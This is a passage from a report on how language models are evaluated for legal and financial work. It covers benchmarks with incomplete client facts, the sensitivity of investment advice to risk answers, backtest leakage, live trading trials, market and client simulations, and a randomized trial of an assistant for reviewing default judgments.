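The lead over the lawyers is believable for questions of this kind, but the results are a poor guide to the market. The products tested were Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, none of which comes from the two companies in the Stanford study. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. If vendors publish only the scores they like, the published average overstates how well the industry's products perform. The testing also dates from July 2025, which is a long time ago for these products.

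The total score also depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* puts the specialised tools six points ahead of ChatGPT on sources, which have a 40% weight, so this gap adds 2.4 points to the specialised tools' total. A firm that checks every citation anyway might give sources less weight, and would then see less reason to pay for a specialised tool.

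### Clients who leave things out

Assuming complete, well-phrased questions is fair when the user is a lawyer, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without a lawyer may leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. Several newer tests account for such omissions.

*Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes SG-LegalClarify, a test of 19 models on Singapore law. Lawyers wrote 1,100 questions and left necessary facts out of 760 of them. For example, a driver caught speeding might ask about the penalty without giving the speed, the type of vehicle or the demerit points already on the licence. Each incomplete question also has a complete version, and the model can ask a simulated user for the missing facts. The difference in score between the two versions therefore directly estimates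 one Γ term, the part of the gap that comes from missing facts.

Without web search, the models asked nothing in about 39% of the incomplete scenarios and asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete ones. Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the right conclusion only 55.6% of the time and a wrong one 32.1% of the time. These cases were probably easier than average, since it is easier to ask about every missing fact when there are few of them. Breda and colleagues found that a symptom checker became more accurate when it interviewed the user first, but these results suggest that asking questions first may not be enough to fix legal advice.

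Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, a set of 262 questions on US immigration law, gave a similar result. Models that asked more questions earned marks for fact-finding but gave no better guidance. Part of the problem was recent changes in the law. The models met 64.0% of rubric items on established law but only 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026, and even the best model with web search met only 43.1% of the recent ones. A benchmark with an old answer key would have hidden this gap, because the key would be as out of date as the models. The best model met 75.4% of rubric items on average but gave a fully correct answer to only 26.3% of questions. The lower figure matters more for applications that can fail because of one missing form.

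Noticing a gap and asking a good question about it also seem to be separate skills. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese test of consultations with laypeople, required models to ask a question so that it could score the question separately from the decision to ask. One specialised legal model was relatively good at spotting omissions but worse than most general models at asking about them.

People who cannot afford a lawyer may need a referral more than an explanation. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on 252 simulated conversations about civil law in six US states. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that the models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law but only 30% to 50% of those for naming a suitable local service.

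Much of this evidence relies on simulated clients, and GPT-5 played the client in the civil-law test. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients' results on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people, and there is no obvious reason to trust simulated tenants more. A simulated client has the missing fact and supplies it when asked, but a real client may be unable to, for example because they have lost the letter that contains it.

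### Advice that turns on one answer

Investment advice is supposed to suit the client's whole situation, including age, income and when she will need the money. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether models manage this, without having to decide which portfolio is right. They invented 1,000 clients, with age, income and savings almost uncorrelated, and had four GPT models build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted simple statistical models that predicted the portfolios from the clients' traits. If s_j is trait j's share of the predictive weight, the concentration of the advice is

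FC = Σ s_j²

This measure of concentration equals 1 when one trait decides everything and 1/k when k traits count equally. It was 0.78 for GPT-4o's allocation to shares, and a single trait with 88% of the weight would by itself contribute 0.77. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight, while income counted for very little. GPT-5.4, the newest and largest of the four, spread the weight more evenly. Web search made the portfolios more diversified, but for three of the four models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

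Relying on a client's single answer about risk is a problem because that answer may change. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same people the same four-option question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009, and 41% of them changed their answer. The researchers gave seven recent models the profiles of 800 of these households twice, changing only the risk answer. The average change in the recommended share of stocks ranged from 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points across the models. Among households whose answer had changed, the range was 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the difference. Recommendations changed about twice as much for clients under 40 as for those aged 60 and over.

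Some movement is right, because people's attitudes do change. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues borrowed a formula from the theory of psychological tests:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers (0.47), and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the client's other facts predict (0.21). This gives λ = 0.33, so an adviser should treat a one-step change in the answer as a third of a step in attitude. The models' advice changed 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have by this standard.

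That multiple is much less certain than the swing. It assumes that a model told "this answer is very reliable" responds as it would to the client's true attitude. It also treats every changed answer as noise, although a financial crisis fell between the two interviews. If the true reliability were 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question, six of the models would still overreact by 30% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be roughly in line. The swing does not depend on the crisis. With a European study that repeated its question after six quiet months, the advice still moved by 11 to 18 points.

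The researchers also tried to make the advice steadier. Warning the models that the risk answer was unreliable reduced the swing, but the models then told clients who had refused all risk to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%, overriding their stated preference. A clarifying question about the change worked far better. It cut the swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when a client had picked the wrong option by mistake, and the models still responded fully to changes that clients confirmed. This test was easier than those in law, where asking questions gave poor results, because the researchers supplied the question and scripted a clear reply. The models did not have to work out what was missing, or apply a difficult rule once they knew.

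Real clients may also disclose much less than a survey profile contains. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Thin Evidence, Thick Priors*, varied the number of financial facts in the prompt from eight to none and changed the client's stated identity. Two clients with identical finances received stock allocations that differed by an average of 4.78 points with all eight facts and 10.34 points with none. With no facts, the model also justified its advice with incomes and debts that were not in the prompt. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, so the numbers may not apply to current systems. Any developer can still copy the design and test at the level of detail its own users provide.

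### Choosing a model for a particular job

Early financial benchmarks such as FinQA and TAT-QA, which Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) survey in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains*, mostly test whether a model can find and combine numbers in company reports. Screening merchants for money laundering requires other skills, which general financial knowledge does not reliably predict.

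*FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese-language benchmark for this sort of review. Nearly half of its 9,742 items test knowledge, and the rest cover eleven specific jobs, such as extracting facts from a file or grading a risk. The researchers ran 33 model configurations and compared their rankings across jobs. The average rank correlation between two jobs was 0.42, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the correlation between matching institutions and classifying risk was −0.03. Nine configurations came first on at least one job.

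They also worked out what a firm would lose by shortlisting the k models with the highest knowledge scores:

Regret(k) = best score of any model − best score on the shortlist

With a shortlist of one, the firm loses no points on risk classification but loses 18.01 on extracting information and 11.21 on quantitative reasoning. With a shortlist of 15, it still loses 6.70 points on writing a review opinion.

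Each model attempted each item only once, so chance accounts for some of the reshuffling, and picking the best of 33 noisy scores exaggerates the regret. But chance can hardly account for 18 points, because the jobs average 460 items, which would put the standard error of a score at about two points on a right-or-wrong task.

A second part, FinRisk-Ask, uses 680 moments from completed reviews at a company. The model sees only what the reviewer had at the time and must either proceed or request more evidence. Where the reviewer had asked for more, the main score is

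ERA = AskR × CRA

AskR is how often the model also asks, and CRA is how often its request then matches something the case lacked. Qwen3.7-Max had the highest CRA, 87.67%, but asked in only 57.80% of these cases, so its ERA was 50.68%. Ling-2.6-1T had a slightly lower CRA (82.58%) but asked in 96.57% of them, and had the highest ERA.

The models generally asked for more evidence too often. They agreed with reviewers more often when the reviewers requested evidence than when the reviewers decided to proceed, by a median of 46 percentage points. Because reviewers requested evidence in 583 of the 680 cases, a model that always did so would agree with them 86% of the time, but it would never finish a review in actual use.

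### Longer pieces of professional work

Some newer benchmarks give models tasks instead of questions. *PRBench* (2025) covers both finance and law, with more than 1,100 expert-written tasks and 19,000 marking criteria. In APEX-Agents, one of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, models use ordinary office software to carry out multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5% (±4.7 points). On Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which tests financial analysts' research work, the best score in November 2026 was 69.47%.

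Models do best when someone has already chosen the inputs. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* gives a model a household's circumstances and scores the model's figures for the household's US taxes and benefits. The best model has an exact-match score of 95.0%. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compares Claude Opus 5 with 12 junior accountants hired to do four simplified, well-defined tasks. The accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

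*DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) sets 21 private-equity and investment-banking tasks that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. Each comes with about 19 files, some of which conflict. The best configuration, using GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found the decisive evidence and did not act on it. The accountants' 37% shows why a score like this should not be judged poor without a human score for comparison. The benchmark also has too few tasks to separate the top four configurations.

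Instructions also change during a task. In *Frontier AI models are struggling*, Toulon describes a simulated bank in which the model searches more than 1,300 emails to find its instructions and receives corrections partway through. On the first attempt, the best three models did more than twice as well as any other.

A firm may still find no benchmark for the job it has in mind. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 29 benchmarks that together cover 924 of 18,797 listed job tasks.

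### Two completed BenchmarkCards

One could fill in a BenchmarkCard for SG-LegalClarify by considering an employee in Singapore who has lost her job and, without a lawyer, asks a chatbot whether to accept a settlement.

| Question | Kind | Answer for SG-LegalClarify | Does it hold for the employee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions? | Task | Qualified lawyers | No, she writes her own |
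| Are the facts complete? | Task | Yes in 1,100 scenarios, deliberately not in 760 | Partly, but she may also misremember facts, and the employer may dispute them |
| One question or a conversation? | Task | A conversation with a simulated user | Partly, she may misunderstand a question or give up |
| Who decides? | Outcome | Nobody, the test ends with the model's answer | No, she decides, and the employer responds |
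| What is scored? | Outcome | Expert-written criteria, marked by three AI models | No, she cares about the money and how long it takes |

For FinRiskAtlas, suppose that a payments company in London has a model review new merchants before an analyst approves or refuses them.

| Question | Kind | Answer for FinRiskAtlas | Does it hold for the payments company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions? | Task | Experts, working from exams, regulations and real records | Partly, the records are realistic but in Chinese |
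| Are the facts complete? | Task | Yes in the main test; FinRisk-Ask stops at the point of a past decision | No, merchants may withhold or forge documents |
| One question or a conversation? | Task | One answer, or one request that gets no reply | No, reviews involve several requests and replies |
| Who decides? | Outcome | The test treats the model's output as final | No, the analyst decides |
| What is scored? | Outcome | Agreement with reference answers or a past reviewer's action | No, the company needs to know who goes on to launder money |

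The company could fix much of the problem with the tasks by translating the items and running the model on a sample of its own past files. A legal clinic could do the same for the employee's case with a few hundred questions in clients' own words. Forged documents are harder to test for, because the company's files show only the forgeries that somebody caught.

Adding more questions would not fix the bottom two rows. Bakshi and colleagues measured how far the advice moved but did not claim to have measured harm, since they saw only the recommendations and not what happened to anyone's savings. A swing of 30 points may cost a client a lot if she sells everything in a bad week for the market, but it costs her nothing if she ignores the advice. The civil-law test likewise did not record whether anyone found a lawyer or settled a dispute.

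FinRiskAtlas includes the prediction of legal outcomes, but the past cases ended without the model's involvement. A firm therefore cannot learn from a correct prediction how a judge would receive a brief that the model had drafted. Similarly, a correct forecast on old headlines does not show what the price would have done if a large fund had traded on it.

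## Historical replay and simulation

A firm can see results without risking money by using historical replay or simulation, both of which are sandboxes in the engineering sense. Historical replay runs a model on past records and scores it against what happened. Simulation replaces the market, the client or the court with software.

### How a backtest works

Traders call a historical replay a backtest. With a language model, it usually goes like this:

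1. The researcher picks a period and a list of shares.
2. For each day in the period, a program collects the news, prices and accounts available by then and puts them in a prompt.
3. The model replies with an order to buy, sell or hold.
4. The program assumes that the order went through at some recorded price and updates an imaginary portfolio.
5. The researcher works out the return and the Sharpe ratio and compares them with a simple alternative, usually buying the same shares and holding them.

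Every step of a historical replay can inflate the result. A list of today's famous companies leaves out the ones that went bankrupt, and many of those on it are famous because their shares rose. The accounts in the prompt may include corrections published months after the simulated decision. The model may have been trained on text that describes what happened next. A trade cannot be made at the closing price if the decision depends on knowing that price. And a researcher who tries several settings and reports the best one has partly selected for luck.

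Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, checked 18 studies for problems of this kind. None fully documented when information became available, what the model could remember, how the researchers chose the shares, or what trading cost. Of the 16 studies where the model's memory mattered, 11 reported nothing about it. One system, FinCon, considered only companies with more than 800 news articles over a span that included the test period, a count that could not have been known before the test. Another, FinMem, used the risk setting that had earned the most during the test. Xu and colleagues picked the studies by hand and graded the reporting, so their review does not show how much any return was inflated, which other researchers have tried to measure.

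### Remembering what happened next

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the rise, and asked whether the price went up or down. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a backtest included the Kodak headline, a correct forecast from the same model could come entirely from memory.

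They turned this question into a measure of look-ahead leakage, which they call lookahead propensity:

LAP = P_up + P_down

The two terms are the probabilities of the answers "up" and "down" when "unknown" is also allowed. Average LAP was well above zero for dates covered by the training data, and fell almost to zero in the year after those data ended. The researchers then had the model forecast share prices from real headlines, and fitted

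next-day return = a + b·signal + c·LAP + d·(signal × LAP)

The estimated d was positive, which means the forecasts are more accurate where the model has memorized more. Without the LAP terms, a one-step improvement in the signal was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. Each standard deviation increase in LAP added 0.067 points to that difference, or about a third.

The extra accuracy disappeared in 2024, after the training data ended. This fits the leakage explanation but is weaker support than it seems, because LAP was then close to zero for almost every company, which left little variation to test. The answers to the bare date question are more direct evidence, because they predicted returns by themselves (t = 3.53) although the model had seen no news.

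In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading systems on GPT-4o and compared their returns before and after the model's training data ended in October 2023. They chose two half-years in which the market rose by almost the same amount (13.79% in mid-2021 and 13.35% in late 2024). Total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. The paper calls this a collapse to "a statistical zero", which seems too strong for a system that kept half its return.

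Xu and colleagues point out that a drop after the cutoff is not enough to show memorisation, because market conditions change too. Two periods with the same overall rise can differ in which shares led it, and by late 2024 many more traders were using language models. Other tests in *Profit Mirage* are more convincing. Three models correctly answered 85% to 93% of questions about past prices and market events, depending on the type of question. When the researchers altered the news, prices or indicators in the prompt, the trading systems kept the same prediction 69% to 82% of the time. Some of those predictions probably should have stayed the same, but a trader who reads the news should change her mind more often than that.

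Leakage is hard to remove. Telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent recall, and hiding a company's name leaves other clues to its identity. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year, using about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of text from before that date. These models appear to contain no information about later years. But they are much smaller than commercial models, so a bank that plans to use a commercial model learns little from a leak-free backtest of one of them.

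Wang (2026) combined several precautions in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. The test released each headline only after the minute of its publication, ran each period with and without identifying names, and covered a rally, a bear market and a crash. In 91 runs of six models, none earned a significant alpha, the part of a return not explained by exposure to the market and to common investment styles. That exposure accounted for a median of 78% of the return, and the shares the models chose did no better than shares picked at random from the same sector. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a ranking based on one run per model may be mostly luck.

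### Bankrupt companies, short periods and free trades

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a backtesting system called FINSABER to deal with the older problems. They began by repeating a published test of FinMem on Tesla shares from October 2022 to April 2023. The published gain was 61.8%. With a broker's commission included, the repeat gained 19.9% using GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% using GPT-4o. The commission is unlikely to explain most of the difference, so the original figure was probably fragile in other ways.

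They then tested FinMem and a similar system, FinAgent, over 2004 to 2024. The program drew shares from the companies that were in the S&P 500 index at the time, including those that later left the stock exchange. These are the average results when it picked five at random for each period:

| Strategy | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
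| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |

FinAgent did better when the program picked shares that had recently risen, earning 14.0% a year against 9.9% for buying and holding. Its average Sharpe ratio was still lower (0.10 against 0.38), which suggests that a few very good periods raised the average return. Neither system had a significant alpha.

The long period also showed that FinAgent was too cautious when the market rose sharply and not cautious enough when it fell sharply, which a six-month test would miss. In years when the index rose by at least 20%, FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buying and holding. In years when the index fell by at least 20%, its ratio was −0.38, compared with −0.28. Most published tests are too short to cover both kinds of year. Xu and colleagues could establish the length of the longest test in ten studies that used real prices, and in eight of them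 it was less than a year.

FINSABER did not remove look-ahead leakage, so the models may have remembered much of the test period. Their failure to beat buying and holding is stronger evidence against them for that reason. Like leakage, most backtest errors make a model look better than it is, so a failed backtest is more informative than a successful one. A firm can reasonably reject a trading model that trails buying and holding after costs, but if the model comes out ahead, the firm still has to rule out memory and luck.

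Trading costs can reverse a conclusion. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) backtested a trader on the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether from May 2021 to May 2026. It returned 96.5% if every order went through perfectly, but 13.6% with realistic execution and risk limits, slightly less than the 14.3% from buying and holding. The risk limits account for some of the drop, because they changed which trades the model could make. Xu and colleagues cite a comparison that better isolates the effect of costs, a one-year reproduction of the TradingAgents system on five shares, in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after.

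Trading costs also affect which model looks best, because frequent trading incurs more of them. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) isolates this effect by running twelve trading policies on identical artificial prices under six sets of assumptions about how orders go through. A firm choosing between models should therefore test them with the fees and delays it expects to face.

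### Forward tests on live prices

The simplest remedy for look-ahead leakage is a forward test, which gives the model today's news and scores it on tomorrow's prices. Those prices cannot be in the training data. The trades can use real money or be simulated, as in "paper trading".

The best-known example is Alpha Arena, in which the research firm Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade for 17 days in October and November 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42% and 59%. But Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that GPT-5, one of those four, lost more than 62%.

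Seventeen days is far too short to show which model trades best, because a strategy would need an annual Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach a t-statistic of 2 in that time. But short tests measure risk much better than skill, since every day adds evidence about how much the account's value swings. A model that can lose half its money in under three weeks is taking too much risk for almost any client, even if its forecasts were unlucky.

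*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 days on US shares and on Polymarket, where people bet on events. Models that ranked highly on LMArena, a leaderboard of general chatbots, did not necessarily trade better. The finding is plausible, but 50 days is too short to rank the models' trading reliably.

A good live result may not come from the language model. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a paper-trading account returned 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 14.4%. But the account ran on "deterministic fallbacks", fixed rules that stood in for the language models, so its success is hardly evidence about language models.

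The largest live record is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), which covers two groups of trading agents built by one laboratory. The first group traded 12 "memecoins" (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) for 21 days through 3,505 accounts funded by customers. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. But each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and then selling cost about 4.6% even if the price didn't move, and a decent forecaster could easily have lost money.

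The second group traded cryptocurrency derivatives from June 2026, mostly with imaginary money. It lost $217,000 by late July at a standard fee and would have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees account for only part of the loss. Over one week in August, 15% of these agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders. The humans came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders, but the gap is wide.

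The record also shows faults that an exam could not. The agents typically borrowed to multiply their positions by five, however volatile the market was, and forced closures rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest conditions to 4.3% in the most volatile. The screen also affected the agents' choices, so a backtest with a different screen would in effect have tested different trading behavior. The screen listed the three cryptocurrencies that had risen most, and agents chose the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not shown.

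### Why live tests leave out market impact

A paper order never reaches the market, so it cannot move the price. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose heavily traded assets so that they could treat any one agent's effect on prices as negligible. Barton and colleagues' paper accounts fill every order at the current price, however large it is.

Real money solves this only if the amount is realistic. A common rule of thumb estimates the effect of an order on the price as

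impact ≈ σ × √(Q / V)

where σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order and V is the value of all trading in the share that day. Suppose σ is 2% and V is $1 billion. A $10,000 order then moves the price by about 0.006%, and a $100 million order by about 0.63%. That is three times the 0.21 points of next-day return that went with Gao and colleagues' signal, and leakage had probably inflated the signal. A strategy can therefore make money in a small live trial and lose it at full size.

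Testing a single account also doesn't show what happens when many accounts use the same model. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the memecoin accounts bought the same token within an hour. A live trial of one account would have recorded a small purchase at the market price but missed the other accounts' purchases.

### Predicting past judgments

In law, researchers replay a decided case by hiding the outcome and asking a model to predict it. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras and colleagues (2016) reported 79% accuracy with a simple statistical model and found that the section on the facts of the case was the most useful part of the text.

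This text came from the published judgments, where the description of the facts already hints at the outcome. A judge who has decided that a dismissal was unfair because a warning letter was missing will describe the missing letter in detail, but the employee's original claim may have mentioned it once, among twenty other complaints. Aletras and colleagues recognised this risk. They could not get the original applications, and assumed that the judgments were similar enough to stand in for them.

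Many later studies have the same problem. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right*, surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% actually predicted court decisions. Forecasting with only the information available before each decision is possible but harder. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) did this in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* and got 70.2% of outcomes right over nearly two centuries. Over the most recent century, their model beat a simple baseline by only about five points.

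Language models may also have memorized the outcomes they are asked to predict, since their training data probably include many published judgments. A fair test would use cases decided after the training cutoff and only documents filed before the decision. A model that did badly on such a test would be a poor choice for estimating a client's chances. A good score would support using the model to forecast similar cases but not to draft briefs, since no record shows how the judge would have responded to a different brief.

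### Markets of model traders

Simulation can produce an answer to such "what if" questions, but the answer's accuracy depends on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones. Researchers have compared the two in a few settings.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, repeated a classic experiment known for producing bubbles. Traders start with some cash and some shares, and trade for 30 rounds. Cash earns 5% interest a round. Each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, so 0.7 on average, and is worth

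0.7 / 0.05 = 14

At the end, the researchers buy back every share for 14, so nobody has a good reason to pay much more than that. The researchers ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six language models. Each model market had 20 copies of the same model.

The average price in the human markets was typically about 21 units away from the correct value, more than the share was worth. The typical error was about 0.7 units for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the models. Grok-2's markets had a bubble and a crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the correct value before recovering. When the researchers mixed the models, prices stayed close to 14 in two markets and formed a bubble in the third.

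Henning and colleagues conclude that markets of language models should not be used to imitate human markets, or even to pilot experiments on people. Their models date from 2024 and each was tested in only three markets, which is a small sample, but the difference from people is very large. A fund that tested its trading strategy against such models would see far fewer bubbles than it should prepare for.

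The models may also have read about the experiment, which is decades old. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), an early case for using models in place of people in economics, discusses the worry that the models will behave as theories in their training data predict, but argues that critics overlook the benefits. That may be fair when the aim is to try out ideas cheaply, but it is less reassuring when the aim is to find out how badly a market could go wrong.

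A firm also cannot simply correct for models being calmer than people, because the models in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* traded less reliably than people did. The direction of the error seems to depend on the type of market and the model, so each simulation needs its own comparison with people.

### Simulated investors

Financial firms might also use simulated customers, for instance to see how people would react to a new advice tool. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?*, tested whether models can reproduce particular investors' decisions. They followed 80 people who traded with virtual money. At the end of each day, they gave a model the person's profile, past trades, holdings and recent platform activity, along with market news, and asked what the person would do the next day.

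The study, known as MILA, covered 1,239 days of individual behaviour, and people traded on 307 of them. These are the results for predicting whether a person would trade:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of actual trading days predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that nobody ever trades | 75.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 78.1% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 79.2% | 34.9% |
| Predict a trade if the person traded the day before | 79.8% | 51.8% |

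None of the five models reliably beat the one-line rule in the bottom row. GPT-5.6-Luna predicted about 329 trading days, close to the true 307, but the person traded on only 182 of those days. A firm that checked only the overall trading rate would have mistaken this for an excellent simulation.

The models did worse at predicting whether people bought, sold or did both on a trading day. The best model was right 42.0% of the time, while always guessing "both" would have been right 41.4% of the time. On days when people only sold, no model was right more than 8.5% of the time, which is a serious weakness if the firm wants to know who will sell in a panic.

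He and colleagues call this a pilot, and their participants had no real money at stake. People may trade more or less predictably when they can lose their savings. Still, the study compares its simulation with the same people's actual choices on the same day, a check that most simulations lack.

### Simulated clients and courts

The simulated clients in the legal benchmarks have not been checked this way, and a language model may describe an eviction in a more orderly way than a tenant who is afraid of losing her home. A legal clinic could adapt MILA's design by giving a model the opening message from a consenting past client, having it continue the conversation as the client, and comparing the facts it disclosed with those the real client disclosed. If the simulated clients disclosed far more than the real ones, the clinic's tests would be too easy.

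Mock courts have similar problems. In *AgentCourt* (2024), language models play the judge and the lawyers on both sides, and the lawyers practise on a thousand simulated cases. This is an inexpensive way to find arguments that an opponent might raise. But a brief that persuades a model judge may not persuade a human one. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o and sympathy did not, while the human judges showed the opposite pattern. A law firm that refined its briefs against a model judge could therefore cut passages that would have persuaded a human judge.

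Simulations are therefore most useful for finding specific faults. If a model invents a precedent in a mock hearing or keeps buying as a simulated market crashes, the firm has found something to fix, even though the judge or the other traders were artificial. Simulations are less useful for estimating how often the fault would occur in practice, because that depends on how often real people create the conditions for it. For the same reason, a run without faults is weak evidence of safety, especially when the simulated people are calmer or more forthcoming than real ones.

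## Controlled experiments on legal work

In a controlled experiment, researchers give a tool to randomly chosen participants, give the rest the same work without it, and compare the results. This can show how people use a model's advice, which benchmarks and replays leave out. Such trials are common in medicine, but there are only a handful in law, mostly with students. One of the student trials, on unpaid debts in Los Angeles, simulated work that court staff do every day.

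### Debt cases that nobody defends

When a company sues over a debt and the debtor does not respond, the court can grant a default judgment, which lets the company collect the money without a trial, for instance from the debtor's wages. Debtors respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in Los Angeles, so court staff usually have to catch a missing document or an expired claim themselves. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at the county's Superior Court receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and have an average of four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements.

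The Stanford-led team audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts from the original lender. Three trained law students spent about 14 minutes checking each file, and the majority view became the answer key. In 4% of cases, the court should have refused judgment, for example because the time limit for suing had passed. In 10%, it should have awarded less money, and in 32% the company should have corrected its paperwork first. If the 4% holds for all 30,000 requests, the court grants about 1,200 judgments a year that it should refuse. The sample contained only seven or eight such cases, so the true number could easily be half or twice that.

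The team then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant finds the relevant pages and extracts quotations and tables. It discards any it cannot find in the original file, then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with links to the highlighted passages. Replacing defendants' names with ones that suggest a different race or sex changed the assistant's average accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

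In the trial, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 cases and decide whether it met seven requirements. The analysis compares 204 reviews from each group. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement (about 93.7% against 88.4%) and took 25.9% less time (about 37 seconds against 49).

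Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, but the analysis includes only 408, and the paper does not explain the difference. The reported p-value of 0.0001 also does not seem to account for correlation among reviews by the same student. If that correlation were 0.1, the t-statistic would fall from about 3.9 to 2.7, though the gain would still be hard to attribute to chance.

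### Little lost between advice and decision

Because the researchers also scored the assistant alone, their results give a direct estimate of the loss from decision mediation:

mediation gap = accuracy of the tool alone − accuracy of people using it

A positive gap means that people did worse than the tool they were using. These are the figures for five of the seven requirements:

| Requirement | Student alone | Tool alone | Student with tool | Mediation gap |
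|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | −1 |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% | −1 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | −3 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | +2 |

The average over all seven is about −1 point, compared with a loss of 30 points in the last step of the patient trial. The students' small lead over the tool is not statistically significant, so it is safest to treat the gap as close to zero.

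The students had several advantages over the patients. They had legal training and a narrow question, so they did not have to interpret a correct recommendation, whereas the patients often had to choose from a list of possible illnesses. The assistant also read the whole file itself, so no user could leave out an important fact, although strictly this removes a task problem, not a mediation problem. The students could check most recommendations in seconds by looking at the highlighted passage. All of these conditions applied at once, and no group saw recommendations without citations, so we cannot tell from the trial which mattered most.

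Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which highlighted passages cut the time for a task by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries written by a model did not help. But in the trial with 46 physicians, citations made wrong advice harder to resist. The difference may be because a reference to medical literature adds authority and takes a while to check, whereas a reader can quickly see whether a line in a court file contains the date.

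This also suggests that highlighting will fail when a document is missing, because there is nothing to highlight. In six of the reviews, the file did not properly establish who had owned the debt, and students caught three of these with the assistant and three without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result. Here, students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

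### A high score for approving everything

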